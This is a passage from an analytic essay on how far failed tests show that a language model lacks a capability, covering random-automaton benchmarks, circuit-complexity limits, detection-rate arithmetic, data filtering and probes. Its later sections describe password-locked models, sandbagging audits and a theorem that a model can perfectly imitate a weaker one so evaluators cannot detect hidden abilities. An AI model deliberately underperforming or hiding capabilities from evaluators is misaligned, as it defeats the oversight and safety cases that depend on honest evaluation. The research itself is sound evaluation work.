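Randomly generated tasks avoid the objection, which someone can always raise when a model fails at Wordle, that it needed more practice with the game. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) drew finite state machines at random, each with three states and a three-letter alphabet. A machine accepts a string if the string leaves it in an accepting state.

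In one task, the model sees a string of 30 letters. A 1 or 0 after each letter except the last shows whether the machine accepts the string so far, and the model has to supply the final digit. For example, if the machine accepts strings with an even number of a's, the input might begin a0b0c0a1. In the other task, the model sees 30 accepted strings of ten letters each and has to complete a new string so that the machine accepts it.

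Gupta and colleagues used two bare prompts that did not explain any of this, one with room for reasoning and one without. They compared the models with a 4-gram predictor, which finds earlier occurrences of the last three symbols and copies what came next. Every language model did worse than the 4-gram on both tasks. But they also tried prompts that explained the structure, either as a three-state machine or as a house with three rooms joined by portals. The table gives the percentage correct with the better of the two prompts in each case.

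| | Last digit, bare prompt | Last digit, structure explained | Completion, bare prompt | Completion, structure explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 82.6 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 92.4 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| 4-gram predictor | 91.1 | – | 89.6 | – |
| Search through all machines | 96.4 | – | 100.0 | – |

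On the last-digit task, adding the explanation raises GPT-5's score from well below the 4-gram's to the level of a program that searches through every possible machine. This is unlikely to be due to a lucky phrase, because the two explanations are worded very differently and gave almost the same score (96.7% and 96.6%). The prompt also didn't contain the answers. Picking out one of the 78,786 languages of this kind takes about 16 bits of information, all of which GPT-5 had to work out from the examples.

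On completion, GPT-5 also improved but stayed slightly below the 4-gram model. Explaining the task does not help every model, since o3-mini got worse at completion when it received an explanation.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generalise to entirely new language reasoning tasks. That conclusion is too strong given their own results for GPT-5. Their narrower finding, that these models do worse than a very simple predictor when given bare examples, held up. They had labelled the bare prompts as the main test and the others as controls, and they remarked that no finite set of prompts captures everything a model might do. Even the narrower finding needs retesting on newer models, because the newest in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Retesting is easy when the test can generate fresh problems. *RELIC* (2025) also generates them, using random grammars of a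 chosen complexity, and asks models whether a given string belongs to the language.

### Looking several steps ahead

Krishnan's automata raised the question of whether a transformer can learn the rule or only the examples it has seen. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) gives a clear answer for small networks. Each cell's next state depended on five cells, not the three that "elementary" implies, so there were about 4.3 billion possible rules. Burtsev trained a four-layer transformer on 950,000 examples, each with a random rule and a random starting row of 20 cells, and tested it on rules absent from training. The network saw ten successive rows and had to predict a later one.

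The network predicted the next row with 96% of the cells correct, where guessing would get 50%. To do that for an unfamiliar rule, it must have worked the rule out from the ten rows. Accuracy fell to 80% for the second row ahead and below 75% for the third and fourth. When the network was given the rule, its predictions for the first two rows were nearly perfect, but accuracy further ahead was still only about 75%, so ignorance of the rule was not the main obstacle.

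With two layers, the network began to predict the next row accurately. Predicting two rows ahead took four layers, three rows took seven, and four rows took ten. Burtsev concluded that the network has to apply the rule one step after another, and that the number of layers limits how many steps it can apply in one pass. The same networks did better when they generated each row and then read it back than when they were asked for the later row directly.

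*Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment with a stricter test that required the whole row to be right. A four-layer network scored 95% for one step and 40% for two. Widening the network hardly helped, but training it to write out the intermediate rows brought accuracy close to 100% for up to four steps.

None of this proves that four layers are too few. A cell's state four steps ahead depends on only 17 cells of the present row, so for one known rule, a table with 131,072 entries would give the answer in a single lookup. Training may not have found a way to compute the answer for billions of rules at once.

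The same study also gave existing language models the automaton as a story about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends and a rule that involves only the nearest neighbours, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 72% of the rounds exactly right one step ahead and 69% four steps ahead. Most of the other models did little better than they would have by repeating the last round. With 20 friends and a five-person rule, no model reached 10%.

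The 72% score probably understates what Gemini could do. A second model extracted the final answers from the text and succeeded only about 80% of the time, so even a model that always answered correctly would have scored around 80%. Unlike the small networks' accuracy, Gemini's barely fell as the number of steps grew, as one would hope for a model that reasons in writing before answering. On the harder version, it may have had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. These models are from 2025, and I would expect a newer one to overturn the failure with 20 friends.

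### Ruling out every prompt at once

A mathematical argument can cover every possible prompt, which no finite list of prompts can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass can therefore compute only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute. The depth of these circuits stays constant as the input grows, their size grows only polynomially, and their gates can count, for example to check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision for a text of n tokens.

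A harder problem is to find the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that problems of this kind are among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows at most logarithmically with input length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve every problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of fixed size can immediately give the correct final order for lists of every length.

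Putting a fixed instruction in front of the list doesn't help, because it only sets some of the circuit's inputs to constants, and the result is still a TC⁰ circuit. The theorem therefore covers every instruction that doesn't depend on the particular swaps, as long as the model has to answer without writing anything first.

Written steps remove the restriction, because each new token adds another pass through all the layers. A model with L layers that writes t tokens before its answer can therefore run up to about L × (t + 1) layers in sequence. For the cups, the model can write the current order after each swap. *Beyond Memorization* cites Merrill and Sabharwal's later proof that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for every problem a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups. The universality constructions of Lewandowski and colleagues avoid the restriction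 in the same way.

So theory can prove that a model lacks a capability, but only under several conditions. The most awkward is that TC⁰ and NC¹ must be different, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Beyond Memorization* lists evaluating logical formulas and deciding whether a graph is connected among the tasks at which such models "provably fail". That is too strong, because the proofs depend on unproved conjectures.

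The theorem also concerns what happens as the list grows without limit. It does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, and that length could in principle exceed the model's context window. It guarantees only that some answers will be wrong, not that the model will score poorly.

The theorem also covers fewer of the famous failures than people tend to assume. TC⁰ circuits can multiply two numbers of any length, so the theorem does not explain why a model gets 4837 × 2964 wrong when it answers directly. They can also decide parity, the task on which Branwen saw GPT-3 learn nothing. They can count identical symbols, and Dai and Fan note that no theoretical result predicts the counting limit they found. The algebra of rearrangements puts the cups problem inside TC⁰ when there are four cups instead of five, yet models without reasoning failed Dai and Fan's test with four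 objects. Real models seem to hit limits of training long before they hit the theoretical ones.

Whether a transformer could predict a cellular automaton many steps ahead in a single pass seems to depend on the automaton's rule. Rule 90 has a shortcut formula, so one pass could in principle be enough. For Rule 110, Neary and Woods showed that predicting a cell many steps later is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a transformer could always do this in one pass, several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different would be the same.

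### Why some claims lasted longer

Most of the reversals came from letting the model write out its steps or telling it what kind of problem it faced. Codex and Opus gained from the first, and GPT-5 with the random machines got both. An evaluator who has tried a hundred rewordings but neither of these changes has made only a weak attempt to elicit the capability. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, using a question that a child could understand, which leaves much less for a better prompt to fix.

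An explanation makes a failure more convincing if it rules out some results. "Goal drift" fits any wrong answer, so it would also have fitted if Lewis's prompt had failed. The claim that notes are useless without landmarks could have been disproved when models tracked objects with reasoning on, but it wasn't. Burtsev's depth explanation was also testable. It implied that more layers or written-out rows should help, and both did.

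Whether a reported failure stands also depends on how broad the claim is. Taelin's claim covered every GPT and every prompt, so a single success by one GPT refuted it. Dai and Fan attach their numbers to a stated prompt, encoding and decoding method, with tools switched off. Stating such conditions first lets anyone see in advance what would count as a refutation. If someone adds them after a counterexample appears, a sceptic could fairly complain that any failure will stand if the claim is narrow enough.

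A claim's age is weak evidence for it, because perhaps nobody has tried to overturn it. Taelin's was the best of these experiments by that standard, because he paid people to look for a working prompt. If they had found none in a year, his claim would have been worth taking seriously.

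## What else can support a claim of absence

Suppose nobody had won Taelin's $10,000 in a year. That would have supported his claim in the same way as one failed request does, but more strongly, because a long search is more likely to find a working prompt if there is one. Call the probability that it does so the detection rate, d, and let p be the evaluator's probability, before the search, that the model has the capability. If a model without the capability always fails, the probability after a failed search is

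p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability (p), and that a search would find the capability 90% of the time if the model had it (d). If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. That is good evidence of absence but far from proof. If the evaluator had started at 90% because earlier versions of the model had the capability, the same failed search would still leave a 47% chance.

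A second method can further lower the probability that the model has the capability if the two methods miss different capabilities. Suppose that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) each have a detection rate of 90%. If their misses are independent and both methods fail to find the capability, the probability falls from 50% to about 1%. If fine-tuning misses exactly the capabilities that prompting misses, the probability stays at the 9% reached after prompting alone.

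The detection rate, d, is difficult to measure because an evaluator can't count the capabilities that a search has missed. Researchers get around this by planting a capability in a model and then searching for it. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a method that recovers 30 out of 30 planted capabilities has a detection rate of at least about 90%, with 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 99%, it would have to recover 299 out of 299.

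### Capabilities that researchers planted

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers could therefore confirm that a model had the capability and then try to recover it without the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in programs, and multiple-choice questions.

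Fine-tuning usually worked. One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long text answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter. Demonstration quality also mattered. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their performance with the password, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for evaluators who take their demonstrations from an older model, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3.

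Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts, so their results don't show how often prompting would detect a locked capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) summarises a later experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) that did test prompts. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capability from password-locked models and from models that had undergone circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on that model would have wrongly reported that the capability was absent.

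In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the search more realistic by including models with no hidden capability. One team prepared five models. Two, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, had a locked capability, meaning that a password raised their score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more. The other three were ordinary models with distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify the locked models. In 160 person-hours without training any models, it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one locked model and wrongly suspected all three ordinary ones.

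The team then had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both locked models. But this kind of training sometimes also improved the ordinary models, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

For a claim of absence, recovering the capability matters more than classifying the model, and here fine-tuning succeeded in both of two attempts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method with a detection rate of only 22% would succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a rate.

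Demonstrations of other tasks did not unlock anything. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a subject they had never locked helped little, while training on one part of a locked subject usually unlocked the rest, even when each part had its own password. So an evaluator seems to need correct answers to the kind of task being tested.

These experiments probably overstate how well fine-tuning finds capabilities that nobody planted. The researchers had just trained the locked models to do the task very well, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. Some tests of models that nobody had locked have greatly underestimated what the models could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind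 of programming flaw. When another project ran the same model with better software around it, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

### Why training finds more than prompting

A failed prompt often gives no hint about what to try next, whereas training provides a signal at every step. Given a correct answer, the software calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would affect the probability of that answer, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that raises it. This works even if the answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, too low for it to appear in any realistic number of random samples. Because training changes the weights and not just what the model reads, it can also remove an obstacle that no prompt gets past.

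The method requires correct answers to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply these for superhuman abilities, such as finding a type of security flaw that no human has thought of. An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but not write one can instead use reinforcement learning, which has the model produce many answers and trains it on the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked capability in programming and in explaining errors.

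Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated was so bad at it that there was hardly anything to reward. One version of the method took 32,000 samples in total. If the model's success rate starts at one in a million, the chance that any of those samples is correct is about 3%. Reinforcement learning therefore has some of the weakness of prompting, since it depends on the model happening to produce a correct answer.

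Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with better tools. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 5% to 71% came from the software around it, with no change to its weights.

### Teaching instead of revealing

A model that fails at long multiplication but succeeds after training on a million worked examples probably learned to multiply during that training, so its later success isn't good evidence that it could multiply all along.

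This error can't produce a false claim of absence, and failure after thorough training is better evidence of absence than failure on prompts alone. But the error can make a capability learned in training look like one the model already had, and whether that matters depends on the claim. If anyone can download the weights, users can do the training themselves, so it makes little practical difference whether the model already had the capability or learned it with little training.

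One check is to compare the amount of training with the breadth of the improvement. A single demonstration can't contain the solutions to thousands of different programming problems, so if training on one restores a model's performance on all of them, the model must already have had the ability. The check is less convincing for multiplication, since one carefully written example could contain the whole method.

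Another check is to give the same training to a model known to have no hidden capability. The ordinary models in Taylor and colleagues' study served this purpose. Their scores rose, so a rise alone does not show that a model has a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on the poor answers the models were already imitating, and even this raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. Such answers can have taught the models very little, so almost any training that disturbs the lock may produce some of the gain.

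The cleanest check is to train the model further on text unrelated to the task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model with 6.9 billion parameters. One kind was trained on text about potentially dangerous biology and then underwent circuit breaking, while the other was trained on data from which that text had been removed. The researchers then trained both on general Wikipedia articles. Knowledge of the subject quickly returned in the circuit-broken models but not in the others. Since the articles were unrelated to the subject, that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

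A score may also rise without reflecting hidden or new knowledge. In the same study, training on deliberately false biology texts often raised a model's score on real biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made it better at guessing on multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the four-option test they started from, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

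### Models that never read about the subject

If a model has never read anything about a subject, we have reason to expect ignorance without testing any prompts. O'Brien and colleagues created such a case by filtering the data for models they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% to 9% of the total. The models did no better than chance on biology questions that offered no answer options, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

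They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject, but this largely failed. By comparison, several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo earlier methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. This makes it much more plausible that the filtered models lacked the knowledge than that they were hiding it.

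But when the test included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could still read and use them. A claim that such a model can't help with a task therefore holds only if the user can't supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. None of their defences, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, held up when a model was both trained further and given such a passage.

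In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a much faster recovery. They removed the most medical 20% of a training set, measured in tokens, and counted how much medical text a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about one billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from, so the model had probably picked up a good deal from the remaining 80% of the training set, or else the measure mostly reflects how medical papers are written. The result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues', because predicting the next word of a paper is a different test from answering questions about biology.

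Glarou and Jaggi also trained a model with an extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps, which made it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This model had the same ordinary training text as the filtered model but needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many. Slow relearning can therefore result from active suppression as well as from ignorance, so it doesn't reliably show what a model doesn't know. Very fast relearning is easier to interpret. When they instead applied a standard suppression method after training, the model's ability to predict medical papers returned almost immediately, and it caught up after 0.15 million tokens.

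How finely the developer filters also matters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document removal took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing suppression applied after training, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. A document filter leaves in medical sentences that appear in documents about other subjects.

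Data removal is good evidence only if the filter catches what matters, and it suits subjects that consist largely of facts. Removing every multiplication problem from the training data wouldn't stop a user from writing out the steps in a prompt. Outsiders also can't check most claims about data removal. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

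### Reading a model from the inside

An internal probe can detect information that a model doesn't express, as one did with answers Gemma never gave. But when a probe finds nothing, it is hard to know whether that supports a claim of absence.

A probe takes a reading of a model's internal state as the model processes an input. Mahran observes that if the readings for two inputs differ, the internal states must differ too, but if the readings match, either the states are the same or the probe has given two different states the same reading. A probe can therefore prove the absence of a distinction only if it loses no information about the state. Real probes lose a great deal of information. For example, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. If a model stores two independent bits, such a probe can read either one but not whether they differ, which is the exclusive-or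 used in Rule 90. The model's later layers could still compute this.

Probes can also indicate a capability that the model lacks. A probe trained on labelled examples may learn the task itself instead of detecting the model's ability to do it. An evaluator can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. In Taylor and colleagues' study, probes for signs of deception correctly flagged one locked model but also falsely flagged ordinary ones, and the team had trouble judging how far to trust the probes.

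Srivastava calculates how much data makes up for an imperfect probe. Suppose the probe looks inside the model to tell whether a prompt is a trigger, and let α₁ and α₀ be the shares of triggers and of other prompts that it classifies correctly. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the rate of unsafe behaviour within a margin e, with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

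m = 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²)

samples of the prompts that users will send. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt needs about 62,000 samples. One that is right 60% of the time needs about 990,000. The formula is generous, and fewer samples might do. It also assumes that the evaluator knows α₀ and α₁, which requires examples of triggers. For a capability that nobody has ever seen the model show, there are none.

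### When the model may not be trying

Models can also underperform on purpose, so anyone who infers an inability from failed tests has to assume that the model was not doing so. In an October 2026 preprint, Mahran examines what an evaluator can conclude without that assumption.

Let P_B(s) be what model B perceives when it receives input s. Two inputs look the same to B if P_B(s₁) = P_B(s₂), so B's perception partitions all possible inputs into groups. The theory's one axiom is that B's reply depends on the input only through P_B(s), so B gives the same reply to any two inputs that look the same to it. The evaluator, A, has a partition too, because A also can't see some differences.

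One of the two central theorems is that if B cannot distinguish s₁ from s₂, and no reply is acceptable for both, then B fails on at least one of them, whatever strategy it uses. For instance, a model that read 4837 and 4887 as the same number would give the same answer when asked to multiply either one by 2964, and that answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

The other theorem concerns a model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and perhaps more. Such a model can behave exactly like any weaker agent whose replies depend only on what A can perceive. Because B perceives at least as much as A, some function h converts B's perception into A's:

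P_A(s) = h(P_B(s))

If the weaker agent's reply is E(P_A(s)), B can reply E(h(P_B(s))), which is the same text. The theorems differ because an agent can ignore a difference it detects but can't respond to one it doesn't.

Mahran illustrates this with 20 possible inputs. Each is a worked solution whose reasoning is either valid or flawed and whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only final answers, so it sends a solution and accepts any reply with the same final digit. One model reads the whole solution, and another reads only the answer. If both always reply with a valid solution ending in the correct digit, they pass all 20 tests with identical replies, and the evaluator can't tell that one of them reads the reasoning. A model that misreads 8 as 3 fails a test, because it gives the same reply to a valid solution ending in 3 and a valid one ending in 8.

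Suppose the evaluator now reads the reasoning too. If the model that can read it cooperates, it shows the ability by returning flawed solutions for flawed ones. If it keeps sending valid solutions, it fails on exactly the same inputs as the model that can't read the reasoning, and the evaluator can't tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. Anyone who infers inability from failed tests therefore has to assume cooperation or bring in other evidence.

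The theory is about whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a capability but not sufficient. A model that can copy any prompt must be able to tell all prompts apart, but it may still be very bad at multiplication. As Mahran acknowledges, the theorem about unavoidable failures therefore hardly applies to language models that can copy. When such a model gets 4837 × 2964 wrong, it probably distinguished the digits correctly but failed to multiply the numbers.

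The main lesson for these models is that nobody can tell a weaker model from a perfect imitation of it by their replies. This is close to a truism, and it isn't a problem under the existential definition, because a model that fails on every possible prompt lacks the capability whatever the reason. It becomes a problem if someone can change the weights later, or if the imitation is perfect only on the prompts the evaluator tries. The password-locked models are an example of both. Fine-tuning could unlock them because it changes the model, and Mahran's result covers only tests of an unchanged model.

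The theory also makes idealised assumptions. It treats perception as all or nothing, whereas a real model may partly detect a difference. It assumes that the model keeps no memory between tests and that the input, including any random seed, determines its replies. Mahran partly relaxes this last assumption. If the replies are random and the model can't tell two inputs apart, it passes the evaluator's test on both with a probability of at most 1/4, and m repetitions reduce this to at most 4⁻ᵐ. A pass is guaranteed to prove that the model draws all the evaluator's distinctions only if every input is tried, which is impossible in practice. The theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a model could compute it, would have enough information about the evaluator to attempt it, or would tend to do so.

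### Inability arguments in practice

Developers use findings of absence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart identify a premise that these arguments often rely on, namely that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. Spelled out, the argument needs at least these assumptions:

1. The evaluators have thought of the important ways in which someone could use the model to cause the harm.
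2. The tests are a good stand-in for the real task, so a model that could do the task would pass them.
3. The elicitation was strong enough to find the capability if the model had it.
4. The model was trying.
5. Users will not get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

If each of the five assumptions independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be only 77%. Planted capabilities provide evidence about assumption 3, and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations provides evidence about assumptions 3 and 4. Neither helps if the tests are a poor proxy for the capability.

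Assumption 5 depends heavily on who the users are. Developers can give evaluators advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart think that these advantages could justify a claim about amateurs with few resources, but that evaluators might not match a government's specialists. The advantages also disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. For a model that might act on its own, they consider the argument even weaker, since the model might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out.

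Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, while better prompts, tools or training might always turn a failure into a success. This is right if an upper bound has to be certain. Their further claim, that failed evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a capability is missing, is too sweeping. It holds for the test in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%, but when a search with a measured detection rate of 90% finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of ten. Their own view that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse also requires failures to count as evidence. In practice, their scepticism is mostly justified, because few evaluators have measured how often their methods miss a capability.

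Developers' published wording reflects some of this uncertainty, as in three examples from 2025 quoted by O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months could lead to a model that reached the company's critical level.

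"Could not rule out" means that the evidence of absence was too weak for the decision at hand. It doesn't claim that the model has the capability or lacks it, so a developer can say it truthfully even if the model fails every test. A statement that a model has not reached a threshold is a claim of absence, so it needs all five assumptions. OpenAI's wording describes a decision and leaves open whether the model has the capability.

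Such precautions can make sense even when the capability is likely absent. After the failed search with a 90% detection rate, there was still a one in 11 chance that the model had the capability. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth using whenever the harm would be more than 11 times as great as their cost. The harm from a product that might help someone make a weapon could easily exceed that threshold, so a developer would need much stronger evidence of absence before leaving the safeguards out.
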